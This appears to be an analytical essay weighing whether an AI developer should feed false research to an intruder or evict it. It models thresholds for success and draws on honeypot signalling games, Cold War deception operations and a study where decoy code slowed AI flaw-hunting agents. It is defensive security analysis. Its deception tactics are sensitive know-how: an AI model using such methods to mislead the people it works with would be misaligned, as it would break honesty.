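That threshold is hard to reach, because the intruder has to copy the file, its analysts have to pass it on, and the rival's engineers have to accept it. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, all three succeed only 73 per cent of the time. The formula sets the threshold a little too high, since it treats every failure as a discovery. But even if a rival that doubted the file ignored it, so that *B* was zero, the threshold would be 70 per cent.

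The answer depends heavily on the delay, which the developer can hardly estimate. A delay of eight months would lower the threshold to 50 per cent. With a delay of two months, feeding would be worse than eviction even if the rival were certain to believe the lie. *D* must also be averaged over all cases where the rival believes the false result, including those where it never builds on it.

A sealed decoy area, a copy of the archive with few real secrets, would reduce the loss of feed material. If it cut *L* from 2 months to 0.5, the threshold would fall to about 57 per cent. But the rival would have less reason to trust an archive that contains little of value, so *p* would probably fall too. With these figures, the sealed area is worth using if it lowers *p* by less than about 21 percentage points.

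A developer can't sensibly weigh an injured patient against a lead of some months over a rival, so it should decide separately whether to allow a deception that might hurt bystanders.

### Would exposure help the deceiver?

Weiss thought the Farewell plan would "succeed even if compromised". He reasoned that if a double agent told the KGB that the Americans were sabotaging its collection, the suspicious Soviets would probably reject everything Line X had stolen.

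This argument changes *B*. Suppose that exposure still sets the developer back 2 months, but the rival then throws away genuine research worth 3 months. Exposure now gives the developer a net gain of 1 month, so *B* is −1. With *L* back at 2, the threshold falls from 79 per cent to about 63 per cent. Feeding can still turn out worse than eviction, even though exposure helps the developer. For feeding to win even if the rival were certain to see through it, the rival would have to throw away more than 5.5 months' worth of genuine research.

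Experiments give Weiss some support. In the Tularosa Study, half the machines on the networks with decoys were fake. They answered scans much as real machines did, but every attack on them failed. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found that these decoys had the greatest effect on red-teamers who had received a warning. According to *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), red-teamers who believed in the deception were more likely to become frustrated and to express confusion and self-doubt. But the wider evidence is mixed. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues cite an earlier survey reporting that decoys work significantly better when attackers don't know about them.

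AI agents can also lose time to decoys they have been warned about. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search software for security flaws. In 300 runs with one model, checking a suspected flaw took about 11 times as long as suspecting it, and checks took up 74 per cent of the time. The researchers then planted harmless code that looked dangerous. To prove it harmless, an agent would have to show that a certain equation has no solution, which is easy with two secret prime numbers but extremely hard without them.

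With the planted code, five models found 39 to 60 per cent fewer real flaws on the same budget. When the researchers warned an agent that there might be decoys, it changed its search strategy but still found 37 per cent fewer real flaws than an agent that had the same warning and searched code without decoys. An agent that skips everything resembling a decoy will also skip some real flaws. Weiss made essentially the same point about the Soviets.

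But these attackers had a fixed amount of time, and a state can take longer. The agents also had to establish that something could never happen, whereas a thief mostly wants to know whether something works. A rival that suddenly distrusts its stolen files can still run the code and benchmark the model weights. If it can confirm 2 of the 3 months' worth of research this way, it will throw away only 1 month's worth, so *B* becomes 1 and the threshold rises to 75 per cent.

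Exposing the deception also comes too late to discredit stolen research that the rival has already used successfully. Weiss's argument is therefore strongest for recently stolen material that is expensive to check, such as reports of failed experiments and claims about very large models.

### When the rival only pretends to believe

A rival that spots the deception has good reason to hide that it has. It can keep copying the false files and searching for more on the same subject, as if its engineers were building on them. The developer would see this activity in its logs and think the deception was working. It might then release more genuine research to keep the channel open, and relax because it thinks the rival is pursuing a dead end.

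Intelligence services have long deceived one another through spies, as MI5 did with its double agents and the KGB did with the CIA agents it turned. A network intruder could do something similar by repeatedly searching for work on a method its employer had already abandoned. The developer would then get a false picture of the rival's plans from the same channel it was using to deceive the rival.

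A rival that rejects the lie can send back its own, making the developer think the operation is working. Suppose the developer then gives away another 2 months' worth of research and loses 1 more month through complacency. Being found out would now set the developer back 5 months instead of 2, and the threshold would rise to 85 per cent.

The developer's best protection is evidence from outside the channel, such as the rival's publications, its chip purchases, or a human source in its laboratory. The developer can also set an end date and a limit on feed material before it starts. Otherwise every sign of success becomes a reason to release more, and the rival can fake those signs.

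### How the share of decoys changes behaviour

So far *p* has been fixed, but a rival's belief depends partly on how many of the files are false. Game theorists study this kind of problem with signalling games. One player knows something the other doesn't and sends a message about it, which may be a lie. The other player updates its beliefs and acts. Researchers look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only its own.

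*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) applies a signaling game to honeypots. The defender can make a honeypot look busy, like a real machine, or make a real machine look idle, like a honeypot. The attacker sees how busy each machine looks and has an imperfect test for disguises. In the paper's example, the test flags 90 per cent of disguised machines and wrongly flags 30 per cent of undisguised ones. The attacker gets 15 points for the right decision on a real machine and 22 for the right decision on a honeypot.

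Suppose that 15 of 100 machines are honeypots and all 100 look busy. On average, the test flags 13.5 honeypots and 25.5 real machines. If the attacker attacks the flagged machines, it gains 25.5 × 15, or 382.5 points, and loses 13.5 × 22, or 297, so it should attack them anyway. With 30 honeypots, it would gain 315 points and lose 594, so it should leave the flagged machines alone. Once the attacker starts to act on the test, the defender has to change its disguises too. The table shows the equilibrium for each share of honeypots. The last boundary comes from putting the example's numbers into the paper's formulas.

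| Share of honeypots | What the defender does | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Under 9% | Makes all machines look busy, or all look idle | Attacks everything |
| 9–19% | Makes all machines look busy | Attacks everything, even flagged machines |
| 19–67% | Disguises some machines and leaves others as they are | Trusts the look of an unflagged machine and usually distrusts that of a flagged one |
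| 67–83% | Makes all machines look idle | Attacks nothing |
| Over 83% | Makes all machines look busy, or all look idle | Attacks nothing |

The attacker's behaviour changes abruptly at these boundaries. By analogy, a rival that thinks 2 per cent of the developer's files are false has little reason to check any of them. It would easily believe a few lies, but they would cause much delay only if they concerned something important. If the rival thinks 40 per cent are false, it will test what it can, and the developer will gain mainly from the rival's checking and doubt. Secret deception therefore requires a few well-chosen falsehoods, while Weiss's exposure argument depends on the rival believing there are many.

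A deceiver can benefit when its victim has a better test for deception. In Pawlick and colleagues' example, when 10 per cent of the machines were honeypots, the defender did best against the attacker with the most accurate test. An attacker with a poor test ignored it and attacked every machine, while one with a good test used it and attacked less often. When 40 per cent were honeypots, the defender did best against the attacker with the least accurate test. In *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games*, Pawlick and Zhu (2017) had found the same pattern in a simpler version, where evidence of deception always helped the attacker and sometimes helped the defender too.

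#### How many decoys are enough?

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, looked for the best number of honeypots. They assumed a defender can't change how busy its real machines are, because people use them for work. As the share of honeypots rises, the attacker attacks less often, whether a machine looks busy or idle.

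In an invented example, a network has 100 real machines, 80 of them busy. The attacker gains as much from attacking a real machine as it loses from attacking a honeypot. With fewer than 80 honeypots, the attacker attacks everything. With 80 to 100, it attacks every idle machine but only some of the busy ones. With more than 100, it leaves the idle machines alone and attacks even fewer of the busy ones.

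The best number of honeypots is at one of those two boundaries, depending on the costs. Up to each boundary, another honeypot gives the defender more information about the attacker without changing the attacker's behaviour. Beyond 100, each extra honeypot only adds to the upkeep.

Real people don't follow these equilibria closely. Katakwar, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of Network Size on Adversarial Decisions in a Deception Game*, had 60 online volunteers play a game of hacking networks of 2, 6 or 12 servers, half of them honeypots. Players won 10 points for attacking a real server, lost 10 for attacking a honeypot and scored nothing if they held back. They held back 52 per cent of the time with two servers, 6 per cent with six and 3 per cent with twelve, although the share of honeypots was the same.

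The players on larger networks could also probe more servers before attacking, which may have made them overconfident. The answers to the probes were false in 14 of the 29 rounds, so they were almost useless as a guide. Professional spies would probably be more careful than volunteers with little to lose. Still, the experiment suggests that a large archive might tempt an intruder to keep taking files even after suspecting that many are false.

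The theoretical models also assume that the attacker knows the share of decoys, which a rival laboratory would not. An intruder who has read genuine files for eleven weeks probably thinks the share is close to zero. The first lie it catches could raise that estimate sharply, and the developer would have no way to tell.

### One copy of the weights, or a steady supply of research

Feeding is a poor choice against a thief who wants the model weights, because a single successful theft gives the thief all it wants. Suppose that losing the weights would shorten the developer's lead by 10 months. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the intruder reaches them while the deception runs, the expected loss is another month. Adding this to *L* raises the threshold from 79 to about 93 per cent. At a 15 per cent chance, feeding can't beat eviction.

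The developer is also unlikely to reach such a high threshold with a decoy model, since benchmarks would soon expose a weak one. Deception can still help by slowing the thief down inside the network, which gives the defender time to cut off access and doesn't require anyone in a foreign laboratory to be fooled. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues found that deception built into individual computers could prevent people from completing a set task, which was to remove information from a virtual network.

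A thief who reads research week after week is a better target. Such a thief is used to taking many files, so one more attracts little attention, and no single document is worth as much as the weights. But the losses grow with time. If a two-month operation gives up 2 months' worth of feed material, as in the original example, a four-month operation gives up 4, and feeding can't win unless the delay also grows. In a sealed area where the loss is only 0.25 a month, a four-month operation gives up 1, and the threshold is about 64 per cent.

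Eviction is also worth less against this thief if its employer has a source on the developer's staff or is likely to break in again. If eviction is worth only half a month, the threshold in the original example falls from 79 to 71 per cent. Adding the two-month sealed area lowers it to 50 per cent. Long-term feeding therefore makes most sense against a persistent thief that the developer can confine but not keep out, and on subjects that take a lot of resources to check.

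Even then, the deception may become less effective over time. *Co-ADAM*, a paper on deception in industrial networks, criticises earlier work for not formally modelling how attackers learn to discount deceptive signals. It cites a study in which honeypots in fixed positions reduced infections during light attacks but did much worse once the attackers changed how they scanned the network. A rival that has wasted a month on one of the developer's methods will probably test the next one more thoroughly.

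### Feeding briefly and then evicting

As a compromise between a long deception and an immediate eviction, the developer can plant a few false files while responders are still mapping the intruder's routes, then evict the intruder as planned. This adds little to what the developer would have lost anyway and keeps most of the benefit of eviction.

Suppose this short deception delays the rival by 2 months if it works and yields intelligence worth another 0.5 months. Being found out loses 1 month, and the extra feed material and other harms each subtract 0.25 months whether or not the deception works. Evicting the rival later is still worth 1 month, the same as evicting it immediately. If *p* is the probability that the deception works, its total value is 3.5*p* − 0.5, which beats immediate eviction when *p* is above about 43 per cent. The table compares the choices in months of lead.

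| Choice | *p* = 40% | *p* = 60% | *p* = 80% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evict now | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Feed from the real archive | −1.7 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Feed from a sealed area | −0.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Feed briefly, then evict | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

Long-term feeding from a sealed area beats the short deception only if *p* is above about 71 per cent. *p* may differ between the two, because the rival has longer to notice that a sealed area is fake. These results favour the short deception partly because its invented cost is so low. If responders finish mapping the intruder's routes in three days, the false files may not have time to reach anyone who would use them.

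Eviction could also expose the deception. Once the rival loses its access, it will ask when the developer noticed and may recheck everything it took in the last few weeks. If this rechecking cuts the likely delay from 2 months to 1, the threshold rises from 43 to 60 per cent. The rival might instead conclude that the developer acted because the latest files were valuable, but the developer would be unwise to count on this.

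Farewell followed the same order on a much larger scale. The CIA began feeding Line X false technology before the expulsions. Stoll also planted his fake SDINET files before the intruder's arrest, and they helped lead to it.

A deception meant to be short can easily run long. If the intruder copies a false file, the team may delay the eviction by a week to see what the intruder does next. The developer can prevent this by letting the people mapping the intrusion set the eviction date. Once they have found all of the intruder's routes, the eviction should go ahead, whether or not the rival has taken the false files.
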